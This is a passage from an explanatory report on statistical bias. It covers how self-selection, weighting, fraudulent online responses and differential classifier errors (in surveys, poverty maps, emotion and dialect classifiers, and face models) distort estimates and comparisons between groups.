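Missing data can also protect institutions. Chasalow and Levy point to the artist Mimi Onuoha's "Library of Missing Datasets" and similar projects, which draw attention to uncollected data, such as statistics on police brutality. In such cases, the people with the power to collect data may prefer not to. A general rule against collecting data on vulnerable groups would make it harder to show how institutions treat them.

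### Randomly selected panels

Giving people a say creates a selection problem. Participation takes work, as *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) stresses, and those who volunteer may differ from those who do not. Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to reduce this difference through sampling. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers invite many people at random and then select members from those who volunteer.

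EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports who remained at each stage of an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection to bring the group closer to targets for age, sex, education and political position.

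| | Answered (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political right | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, and the final draw reduced some of these differences. But all 40 members still came from the one in 40 invited people who were willing to spend two weekends discussing AI. The organisers also noticed that the members voted regularly, which suggests that they were more politically engaged than their neighbours.

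Even a random panel of 40 would be a poor opinion poll, because its standard error on an evenly divided question would be about 8 percentage points. The standard error would be about 10 points for the 24-member Irish jury on AI in healthcare described in The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Both panels produced recommendations, 20 in Switzerland and 25 in Ireland, and for that purpose including a range of people matters more than matching exact proportions.

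Larger panels can measure opinion better. In March 2024, organisers in Taiwan texted 200,000 random mobile numbers to recruit people for a discussion of AI and false information. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that they received 1,760 valid responses and that 447 people took part. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has said the 447 mirrored the population in gender, education, residence and occupation. But Liu reports that 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of digital practitioners, which is hard to reconcile with a match on occupation.

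The organisers of an American panel in October 2025 also surveyed people who did not take part, which helps to separate the effect of the discussions from other changes in opinion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 national participants and a control group of 273. A month later, the same laboratory brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies as partners. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls them a "representative sample" but does not specify which traits they shared with the population of either country.

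None of these panels had the power to make decisions. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs called its participants' opinions "important references" for policy, and Meta described its forum as consultation. Some writers want to go further. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes randomly selected assemblies that would give or refuse consent to uses of data for a whole community. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Tang call for a global citizens' assembly on how fast AI development should go.

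The membership of such a panel matters more when the panel has more power. If a group makes up 1 per cent of a population, a random panel of 40 has about a two-in-three chance of including no one from that group. Organisers can reserve seats for small groups, but they have to decide which groups qualify.

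## Whether size or adjustment makes up for selection

Researchers can test the competing views about selection when the true figure for a population later becomes known, for example from an election or an official register. The best-known case is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) recount in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. The magazine received over two million replies, mostly from car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers, and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. The poll's size did not make up for selection. Pollsters today can also adjust for selection, and several later cases show how far that helps.

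### Three surveys of vaccination

In spring 2021, three large organisations ran online surveys asking American adults whether they had received a Covid-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys with the official count of first doses from the same period, kept by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

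| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 every two weeks | 1,000 a wave |
| Recruitment | Random sample of active Facebook users, invited in their news feeds | Random households from the Census Bureau's address list, if it had a phone number or email for them | Online panel, recruited by post from random addresses |
| Weighting | Age, gender, state, other traits known to Facebook | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | Age, gender, education, race, region, income, party (in some waves) |
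| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
| Random sample with a similar error | 9 people | 13 people | 140 people |

The last row gives the effective sample size that follows from each error if the standard deviation is 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. For the Facebook survey it is 0.25/0.17², or about 9. Bradley and colleagues, using Meng's identity, calculated that it was below 10 in April. The figure for Axios–Ipsos is rougher, because the error of a single wave of 1,000 answers is partly due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for Axios–Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

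The CDC revised its official count as late reports arrived, and Bradley and colleagues allowed for a remaining error of 5 per cent in either direction. Within that range, the Facebook estimate would be 14 to 20 percentage points too high, and the Census estimate 11 to 17.

Facebook's weights left out education and race. In late March, people who had not gone beyond high school made up 21 per cent of the weighted sample but 39 per cent of American adults. They were less likely to have had a vaccine, so under-representing them pushed the estimate up. If each education group had the vaccination rate that the Census survey recorded for it, the wrong mix of education would account for about 3 points of the error, which was about 11 points at the time.

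The Census survey is a better test of weighting, because the Census Bureau did adjust for education and race. Only 14 per cent of its respondents in late March had no more than a high-school education, and the weights raised this to the correct 39 per cent. By May, its estimate of vaccination was still 14 points too high. So among people of the same age, sex, race and education, either vaccinated people were more likely to respond or some unvaccinated people said they had been vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and living in a rural area mattered. Neither large survey weighted on these traits, and US census agencies cannot ask about party.

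Another of their checks suggests that recruitment mattered more than weighting. They weighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey only by age and gender, which made its weights as crude as Facebook's. The survey then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Facebook's overestimated it by 11. Ipsos had recruited its panel from nearly all residential addresses and lent tablets or internet access to members who had none. Removing the 21 people in that wave who had received this help raised the estimate by half a point. About half of the panel members Ipsos approached for a survey replied, whereas the Census Bureau received roughly 75,000 answers from the million or so people it contacted. But joining the panel was also voluntary, so the Ipsos sample had already been through an earlier round of selection.

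A small sample size does not in itself protect a survey from selection bias. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

### Whether a biased survey can track change

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey at Carnegie Mellon University, replied to an earlier version of the article. They accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination, but said they had designed it for other purposes. It was supposed to detect sudden rises in symptoms within days in each county, which takes tens of thousands of responses a day. A constant error would not prevent this. For much of the pandemic, states where more respondents knew someone in their community who was ill also reported more cases.

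The error in the vaccination estimates grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani use a simple model to show that this could happen without any change in who responded. Suppose that half of adults are keen on vaccines and half are sceptical. Sceptics are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey, so four-fifths of respondents are keen. When 20 per cent of keen adults are vaccinated, the true rate for all adults is 15 per cent and the survey gives 18. When 80 per cent of them are vaccinated, the true rate is 60 per cent and the survey gives 72. The error grows from 3 points to 12, although everyone is as willing to answer as before. The data defect correlation also rises, so a rise in it does not prove that the data have become worse.

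The same model weakens the claim that the survey could measure change. The true rate rises by 45 points and the estimate by 54, so the survey exaggerates the increase by a fifth. It gets only the proportional growth right, since both rates quadruple. Bradley and colleagues report a similar problem in the real data, where both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a survey's accuracy depends on the quantity being estimated. Between February and May 2021, the Facebook survey's median error was 12.8 points for the American vaccination rate but only 0.7 points for the change from one week to the next. The effective sample size was 15 for the rate and about 10,000 for the change. However, the official rate was rising by only 3 or 4 points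 a week, so an error of 0.7 points is again about a fifth of the change. The effective sample size for the change is large partly because random samples also measure small changes poorly, since the sampling errors of both weeks affect the result.

The survey estimated the gap between men and women more accurately than the overall rate. Its median error was 3 points for the gap, against 18 for the overall rate in the same analysis. The errors for men and women were similar, so subtracting one estimate from the other removed most of the error. The survey correctly showed a higher rate among women but understated the gap.

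Reinhart and Tibshirani also defended comparisons between states. Bradley and colleagues had ranked the states by estimated and official vaccination rates and measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of states that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the Facebook survey it was 0.31 in late March, so about two pairs in three were in the right order, compared with one in two by guessing. In May it was 0.78, or about nine pairs in ten. The Census survey's correlation rose similarly, from 0.26 to 0.74.

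According to Reinhart and Tibshirani, the March ranking was poor mainly because the task was hard. Most adults were not yet eligible for a vaccine, and the states' true rates were all between about 20 and 40 per cent. They simulated random samples and found that a sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as their survey did in March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. These numbers are a small fraction of 250,000 but far above 10. An official could have used the May rankings to decide which states needed more help, but could not have used the estimates behind them to judge how close a state was to herd immunity, because those estimates were on average at least 16 points too high.

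Trends are reliable only while the same kinds of people keep answering. From late July 2021, the estimates from both large surveys hardly rose, while the official count continued to climb for months. Errors in the count may explain some of the difference, but anyone relying on the surveys would have concluded that first vaccinations had almost stopped.

Yang and colleagues also examined the Indian version of the Facebook survey, which had a median error of 39 percentage points in the vaccination rate. After weighting, 74 per cent of its respondents had been to college, against 13 per cent of Indian adults. A telephone survey of about 2,700 randomly chosen people did better, but its estimate was still 16 points too high, even though its weighted sample closely matched the census on education and on the split between town and country.

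### Wrong answers as well as missing people

Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection is that the framework leaves out measurement error, meaning untrue answers. If half of a population has been vaccinated, but an interviewer is so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to have been, the estimate will be 50 points too high. Anyone who puts this error into Meng's formula will get a large data defect correlation and wrongly blame selection for an error caused entirely by the interviewer.

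The wording of the questions makes this a practical concern. The Facebook and Census surveys asked people whether they had received a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with answers including "Yes, I have received the vaccine" and "Yes, a member of my immediate family". Someone embarrassed about being unvaccinated could say yes without lying. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest this may be one reason the two large surveys gave similar results and the small one did not. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures every kind of error, and suggest that the Axios–Ipsos wording might also have led people to misreport. An experiment that gave both questions to similar groups of people could have shown whether the wording changed the answers, but neither side had one.

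The remedy depends on which explanation is right, though the estimates were equally far from the official count either way. Better recruitment would not help much if people were answering untruthfully, and a better question would not help if the unvaccinated were not answering.

Bradley and colleagues argue that once a survey is known to be biased on one question, it can no longer be assumed to be representative in general, so researchers who use it for another question must give a reason to trust it there. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe researchers who did this. Before using the Facebook survey to study Covid-19 precautions in schools, the researchers compared its school attendance figures with two datasets collected from school districts and found good agreement.

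### The Xbox polls

Adjustment worked far better for a sample that looked much less representative. In the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election, about 346,000 people answered a poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console, many of them more than once. Men made up 93 per cent of the sample but 47 per cent of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65 per cent of the sample but 19 per cent of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52 per cent of the votes cast for the two main candidates.

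Wang and colleagues adjusted the answers using multilevel regression and poststratification. They divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and vote in the 2008 election, and took the size of each cell from the 2008 exit polls. Their estimate for the day before the election differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington DC, the average error was 2.5 points.

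The estimates for groups that rarely play video games were also good. The adjusted figure for Obama's support among women aged 65 and over was 49.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent in the 2012 exit poll. Among the 30 largest groups defined by two traits, the biggest errors were for white moderates (7 points) and for white independents, female moderates and white liberals (5 points each). For most moderates and independents, party and ideology reveal little about how they will vote, so these traits were less useful for the adjustment.

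Success in one election is limited evidence, and Wang and colleagues did this analysis after the result was known. But they used only population figures available before the election, so a pollster could have made the same correction in time. Most surveys, however, lack anything that predicts their answers as well as party allegiance and previous vote predict a person's choice of candidate.

Changes in who responds to polls can also distort trends. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) concluded that the apparent swings in support during the 2012 campaign were mostly artefacts of the samples, and that real swings were small. If a candidate does badly in a debate and some discouraged supporters stop answering polls, the candidate's support will seem to fall even if nobody has changed their mind. A pollster who assumes that selection is constant will mistake this for a change in opinion.

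### Weighting ordinary online panels

Most online polls ask about many subjects, and no single trait predicts the answers to all of them. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested how much weighting helps such polls. They bought more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that poll volunteers and compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys.

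The researchers tried three techniques, alone and in combination. Raking adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the totals for all of them match the population. Matching takes a file of people that mirrors the population and finds the most similar respondent for each. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the sample and gives more weight to the less likely ones. They applied every technique first with basic demographic traits, then with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical Christianity added.

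The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 points on average, and no procedure brought the average error below 6 points. The choice of traits mattered more than the technique. Adding the political traits reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points, while the most elaborate technique was never more than 0.3 points better than simple raking. Weighting with the political traits cut the average error on questions about political engagement from 22.3 points to 10.6, but adding those traits made the estimates for personal finance questions slightly worse.

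With the best procedure for each sample size, estimates from 8,000 interviews were only 0.2 points more accurate than estimates from 2,000. In *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis*, Gelman objects that the study left out multilevel regression. Including it might have improved the results, but only with good population figures for additional traits.

Pew repeated the comparison in 2021 with about 30,000 interviews, this time including panels recruited from random addresses, and weighted all six samples the same way. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error across 28 questions of 5.8 points for the three volunteer samples and 2.6 points for the three random ones. Because the weighting was identical, the difference must come from who was in the samples and how they answered.

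The volunteer samples were more accurate than the random panels on at least one question, turnout in the 2020 election. All three random panels overestimated it by 8 or 9 points, even though their weights accounted for voter registration and volunteering. Two of the volunteer samples were within 1 point, and the third was 3 points too high. People who agree to join a survey panel seem unusually willing to vote.

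Much of the volunteer samples' error came from people who were not really answering the questions. Pew asked everyone 16 yes-or-no questions, and 8 per cent of the volunteers said yes to at least ten of them, compared with 1 or 2 per cent of the random panels' members. Among volunteers who described themselves as Hispanic, the figure was 19 per cent. Such respondents distort estimates of rare behaviour the most. If 5 per cent of adults do something, and 8 per cent of respondents say yes to everything while the rest answer truthfully, the estimate will be 0.92 × 5 + 8 = 12.6 per cent, more than twice the true figure.

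*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that the usual methods for making volunteer samples more representative assume that the answers are accurate. Weighting cannot remove errors from inaccurate answers, and can increase them if careless respondents claim to belong to an underrepresented group, whose members get extra weight.

Language models have since made fake answers easier to produce. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a conference talk by a pollster critical of volunteer samples, collects recent estimates. Westwood and Frederick found signs of AI in 4.4 per cent of cases on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and considered this a minimum. Zhang and co-workers put the share at 6 to 20 per cent on most of the panels they tested and 41 per cent on one.

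Fraudulent survey responses can produce a false trend. In 2024 the polling company YouGov ran a survey for the Bible Society that seemed to show young British people returning to church. Langer reports that YouGov later found that some of its fraud checks had not worked properly, and that there were enough fraudulent respondents to shift the key result by a few points.

### Phone locations and health volunteers

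Mobile-phone location data avoid false answers because nobody is asked anything, but they cover only people who carry a phone with the right apps. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (2021), Coston, Guha and co-workers checked such data against North Carolina voting records, which list the age and race of the people who voted at each polling place. They found that older and non-white voters were less likely to appear in the phone data.

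Governments were using such data at the time to plan their response to Covid-19, which is most dangerous to old people. Suppose two neighbourhoods each send 1,000 people to a clinic, and the data capture 10 per cent of visitors from the younger neighbourhood but 6 per cent from the older one. An official who counts phones will see 100 visits from the younger neighbourhood and 60 from the older one, and may send the older one too little help. Multiplying both counts by the same constant would not correct this, because the error differs between the two places. Location data usually come without the phone owner's age or race, so an analyst needs another source, such as the voting records, even to discover the problem. That check does not cover people who cannot or do not vote.

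Among the volunteers of UK Biobank, the census-based weights of Van Alten and co-workers removed about 69 per cent of the bias in associations, even when the weights left out the two characteristics being compared. This is more than twice the share of error that weighting removed in Pew's first test, although the figures are not strictly comparable, because one concerns associations and the other averages.

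The census records were unusually good for this purpose because they let the researchers correct for combinations of traits as well as for each trait separately. The study was also large enough that weighting still left the equivalent of about 160,000 people. The same weights would have reduced a study of 1,000 volunteers to the equivalent of 320.

Comparison with the census could confirm the improvement only for characteristics the census records. The census has no blood pressure readings or genetic data, so the weights may have reduced the bias in findings about those by a larger or smaller amount.

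### Conditions for a successful correction

How unrepresentative a sample looks is a poor guide to how well researchers can correct it. The Xbox sample had far too many young men, but its adjusted estimate was within a point of the election result. The Census survey matched the population on age, sex, race and education after weighting, but its estimate of vaccination was 14 points too high. The Xbox researchers had measured traits that largely accounted for people's votes and had population figures for them. The Census Bureau also had population figures for the traits it used, but those traits did not account for the link between being vaccinated and answering the survey.

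A large sample is valuable once researchers have the right traits to adjust for. If 7 per cent of the Xbox respondents were women, there were about 24,000 of them, enough to estimate how women of different ages and parties would vote. A sample of 1,000 with the same makeup would have contained about 70 women, hardly any of them over 65. Size can therefore make up for a group's being rare in the data, but not for differences between the group's members who are in the data and those who are not.

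Corrections of this kind also need real people who answer truthfully, and that is harder to assume of paid online panels now than it was in 2012. Researchers who want only a trend or a ranking can tolerate large errors in the estimates themselves, if the error stays roughly constant over time or is similar in all the places compared. To check this, they need outside figures from more than one date or place.

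When an official figure exists for one question, researchers can use it to improve estimates for related questions. Bradley and colleagues report that since June 2021, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC have weighted their Covid-19 surveys so that the vaccination rate matches the CDC's count. The vaccination rate can then no longer be used to test the survey, but the weights may improve estimates of closely related opinions, such as reluctance to be vaccinated. They will do little for questions unrelated to vaccination.

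## Whether model errors distort comparisons between groups

A researcher who has records on a whole population has no selection bias to correct. But if a model labels the records, its errors can create a false difference between groups or hide a real one.

Suppose a model sorts every comment on a news site into hostile or civil. Most of its training comments came from speakers of one dialect, group A, and few came from speakers of another, group B. In both groups, 20 per cent of comments are hostile. For group A, the model finds 90 per cent of the hostile comments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civil ones. For group B, it finds 70 per cent and wrongly flags 15 per cent. The shares it labels hostile are

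group A: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 5 = 22 per cent

group B: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 15 = 26 per cent

Group B seems more hostile, although the groups do not differ. The same errors could also hide a real difference. If only 13 per cent of group B's comments were hostile, the model would flag about 22 per cent of all the group's comments, and the groups would look the same.

Model errors can create a false gap between groups, or reverse a real one, when the error rates differ between the groups. This is called differential error. If a model instead identified 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of other cases in every group, equal groups would look equal, and a real gap would shrink by 15 per cent but keep its direction. A check of overall accuracy can miss differential error. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) gives an example in which predicted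 treatment effects were right on average but too low for the larger group and too high for the smaller one.

### A separate correction for each group

A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards to the true share:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of true cases found − false alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. It gives (22 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 20 per cent for group A and (26 − 15)/(70 − 15) = 20 per cent for group B.

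The correction fails if the researcher pools the groups. With equally large groups, the average error rates are 80 and 10 per cent. Using these for both groups gives about 17 per cent for A and 23 per cent for B, so the false gap grows from 4 points to almost 6. Pooling also causes problems for prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the model's average error. The model overestimates A by 2 points and B by 6, so subtracting the average of 4 from both leaves the gap unchanged. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows that the remaining bias equals the difference between the groups' average errors, however many cases the researcher labels. Each group therefore needs its own validation sample.

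*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) describes a simple test of whether the prediction error varies with the characteristic under study. With two groups, the test compares their average errors. In the example, labelling 500 random comments from each group would give an estimate of the 4-point bias with a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too imprecise to be confident that there is any bias. With 2,000 from each, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Group B needs about three times as many labels as group A for the same precision, because the model makes three times as many errors on that group's comments.

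The labelled cases must also resemble the rest of their group. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that if a model makes more errors on widely seen posts, a correction that uses error rates from a validation set chosen for convenience will be wrong.

Comparisons of rare events are especially vulnerable to model errors. Suppose one comment in 1,000 contains a threat in both groups, and the model finds 90 per cent of threats but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other comments in group A and 2 per cent in group B. It will flag 1.1 per cent of A's comments and 2.1 per cent of B's, so threats will seem almost twice as common in B. Correcting for this means subtracting each group's false alarm rate from its nearly equal flagging rate, so a small error in the estimated false alarm rate can be larger than the true rate of threats.

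*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searches police crash reports for pregnancies, avoids this by applying the correction only to reports picked out by a first search. About 78 per cent of the reviewed cases in that group were genuine. The formula also gives no useful estimate when a model flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on AI agents reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was zero or below.

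### Shrinkage towards the average

Models that predict an amount, such as a village's wealth, tend to give predictions that are too close to the average. Suppose the average wealth score is 50, and each prediction lies 60 per cent of the way from this average to the truth. A region with a true score of 45 gets 47, and a region with a true score of 55 gets 53. The gap of 10 points becomes 6. In general, if

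prediction = average + *k* × (truth − average)

then subtracting one group's prediction from the other's gives

predicted gap = *k* × true gap

This shrinkage results from training models to make their errors small. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) gives the example of a village with a wealth score of 80. If a model has seen one such village and thousands with scores near 70, predicting a score closer to 70 gives a smaller error on average. Even for the best possible predictor, *k* equals the share of variation in wealth that the predictor explains, so only a perfect model avoids shrinkage.

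Pettersson and his co-authors trained models on satellite images and survey data from 30 African countries. The models explained about 75 per cent of the variation in wealth. On average, *k* was 0.79, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 8.

Shrinkage makes a country look more equal than it is. If *k* is 0.6 everywhere, the standard deviation of predicted wealth across villages will be 40 per cent too small. Fewer villages will also appear to fall below a fixed poverty line. With a line of 30, a village with a true score of 26 gets a prediction of about 36 and no longer counts as poor. But uniform shrinkage leaves the order of villages unchanged, so a programme for the poorest fifth would still reach the right villages.

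The simplest remedy is to estimate *k* from places with known wealth and use it to restore the spread of the predictions. Pettersson and colleagues also tested a more flexible correction on average wealth in local regions. It raised *k* from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. Another approach penalises a model during training for errors in any fifth of the wealth distribution. It raised *k* to 0.99 in their tests, but the models then explained only 67 to 70 per cent of the variation. The map that predicts single villages most accurately is therefore not always the best for comparing groups of villages.

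Stretching the predictions assumes that the remaining errors are the same in the groups compared. If an aid programme gives villages metal roofs, and metal roofs raise the model's predictions of wealth, the predictions will overstate how much richer the programme made the villages. Stretching them will enlarge this error.

### Satellite maps of wealth

*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) compared wealth predictions with surveys in ten countries. On average, the models predicted too much wealth in rural areas and too little in towns. Because towns were richer, this is the pattern one would expect if predictions shrink toward the mean.

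The researchers then simulated a programme that gave aid to the poorest fifth of regions. In eight countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have with survey data. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth is less closely tied to living in a town, rural areas received 2 to 3 points more. The models had probably learned to associate built-up areas with wealth, and so missed poor people in towns.

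These shifts between town and country were small compared with the errors about particular places. Nationwide, the programme selected between 54 and 71 per cent of the regions it should have chosen, depending on the country. When it targeted the poorest fifth of rural regions only, the range was 38 to 73 per cent. Much of the maps' national accuracy comes from satellite images showing clearly whether a place is built up, which helps less in telling poor villages from richer ones.

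Aiken and colleagues tried shifting the predictions so that the urban and rural averages matched the surveys. This often brought the allocation closer to the correct one, but could make it worse in the two countries where the programme had missed the urban poor. The adjustment also required accurate records of which regions were urban. When the researchers inferred that from the images as well, most of the benefit disappeared.

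Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, report the same pattern in East Africa, with predictions for unsurveyed areas too high in poor and rural places and too low in wealthier, urban ones. Methods that take location into account improved overall accuracy but helped little where predictions had been worst. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) reports more encouraging results from Indonesia, where models that used clusters of poverty reduced the share of poor households that a programme would miss to between 20 and 24 per cent. The gains were greatest in urban areas, though, so the two results may be compatible.

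Better input data may matter more than a better algorithm. *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* (Corral, Henderson and Segovia) found that machine learning could rival traditional poverty mapping. But the version closest to existing practice, which used only public geographic data, produced estimates that compared poorly with true poverty rates and was no better than traditional methods for choosing aid recipients.

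*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) combined satellite data with mobile phone records to map poverty in Sri Lanka. The best map found 83 per cent of the poorest quarter of local areas, as ranked by a census index of household assets, while a ranking by night-time lights found 45 per cent. Errors were 10.8 per cent higher in areas much richer or poorer than their neighbours, such as a poor settlement in a rich district.

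### Classifiers that misjudge a dialect

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They scored the tweets for features of African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and had people label the emotions in 875 of them. Only African American speakers of the dialect decided the labels for tweets with many of its features.

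SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly labelled as angry 25 per cent of the non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60 per cent of those with many. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, made this error less often overall, but the error was still 2.8 times as common in the dialect. The model also missed joy four times as often in the dialect.

These errors carry over into comparisons between places. Across Los Angeles, SpanEmo found more anger in tweets from neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). The neighbourhoods may also have differed in how often people tweeted in anger, so the correlation may be partly real. But the gap in false alarms between dialects could produce such a correlation without any real difference. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo's score reached 0.05, a low threshold that probably led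 to more false alarms in both dialects. A higher threshold might give a smaller gap.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same messages written in African American English and standard American English, so that differences in ratings could not reflect real differences in content. All 19 rated the African American English versions as angrier, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 rated them as more toxic, by 9 points. All 19 also rated them as less professional, by 77 points, but this gap is harder to interpret because people disagree about whether professional writing must use the standard dialect.

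The experiment used only 35 pairs of texts. Changing a person's name in a text had much smaller effects than changing the dialect. For example, Black names raised the share of texts that models labelled aggressive by 1.2 percentage points. Only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons between names were statistically clear.

Törnberg warns that researchers are unlikely to notice such bias by checking a model against a small set of human labels. Such a set will usually contain too few texts in the dialect to measure their error rate separately.

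Two other studies tested whether language models agree more with some groups of annotators than with others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no clear tendency for three models to agree with annotators of a particular gender, race or level of education. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no significant differences between annotator groups in three datasets. These results are compatible with those of Dorn and Törnberg, who tested whose writing the models misjudge. A model can agree equally often with Black and White annotators and still overestimate anger in African American English.

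### Faces and skin tone

*Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of commercial systems using photographs of parliamentarians, found that the systems misjudged the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men (reported in *Fairness through Feedback*, 2025). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the companies had greatly reduced these gaps by 2019.

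Smaller gaps appear in other tasks. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) tested a model that recognises emotions in faces. The share of expressions it correctly detected differed between skin-tone groups by up to 11 percentage points. If half the people in each of two groups were smiling and false-alarm rates were equal, an 11-point gap would create a false difference of 5 or 6 points in the measured share of people smiling. Only about 2 per cent of the images showed dark skin, so there were few images for training the model on this group or measuring its errors on it.

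*Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports that darker skin tones are scarce in several widely used face datasets, including some made to test fairness. The paper used its own classifier to count the skin tones, so the classifier's errors could affect the counts.

### Models that confuse the groups

In some studies, a model assigns each record to a group. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to identify remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and then compared their pay with that of other jobs. With the model's labels, remote jobs paid about 9 per cent more than comparable on-site jobs. After Farahat corrected the labels, the difference was about 15 per cent.

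The model rarely classified on-site jobs as remote, but it classified 55 per cent of remote jobs as on-site. It identified short postings that mentioned remote work at the top but missed long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs. The remote jobs it missed paid about 8 per cent more than similar ones it identified, so misclassifying them lowered average pay in the remote group and raised it in the on-site group.

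Many researchers check a classifier by reading the records it has flagged. That check would have shown this model to be highly precise, but it would not have revealed the bias, which came from records the model had wrongly left unflagged. The bias disappeared when Farahat removed these misses, but not when he removed the false alarms. A larger sample would not have removed the bias. In 200 repeated samples of the same size, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval never contained the correct value.

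Software errors can also distort findings about children's speech. Children wear recorders all day, and software assigns each stretch of speech to the child, another child, a woman or a man. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the software mistakes a brother for an adult, children with siblings will seem to hear more adult speech than they do. In 6,638 short clips, human coders found no relation between how much a child spoke and how much other children spoke. For the same clips, the correlation was 0.39 in one program's labels and 0.07 in another's. Researchers using the first program might conclude that children talk more when other children do, even though the correlation arose only because the program confused their voices.

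Incomplete records of group membership can reverse a comparison between groups. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examined racial disparities in health care when information on patients' race arrives late. Depending on the condition or test, 5 to 14 per cent of the errors in comparing two groups made the wrong group appear to have the higher rate.

### Biased labels and poor proxies

More data on a group can help if the model makes errors because it was trained on too few examples, but not if the labels themselves are wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of group B's comments are hostile, but annotators also mistake 10 per cent of its civil comments for hostile ones. They will then label about 28 per cent of B's comments as hostile, and the correction formula will return that figure however many comments they label.

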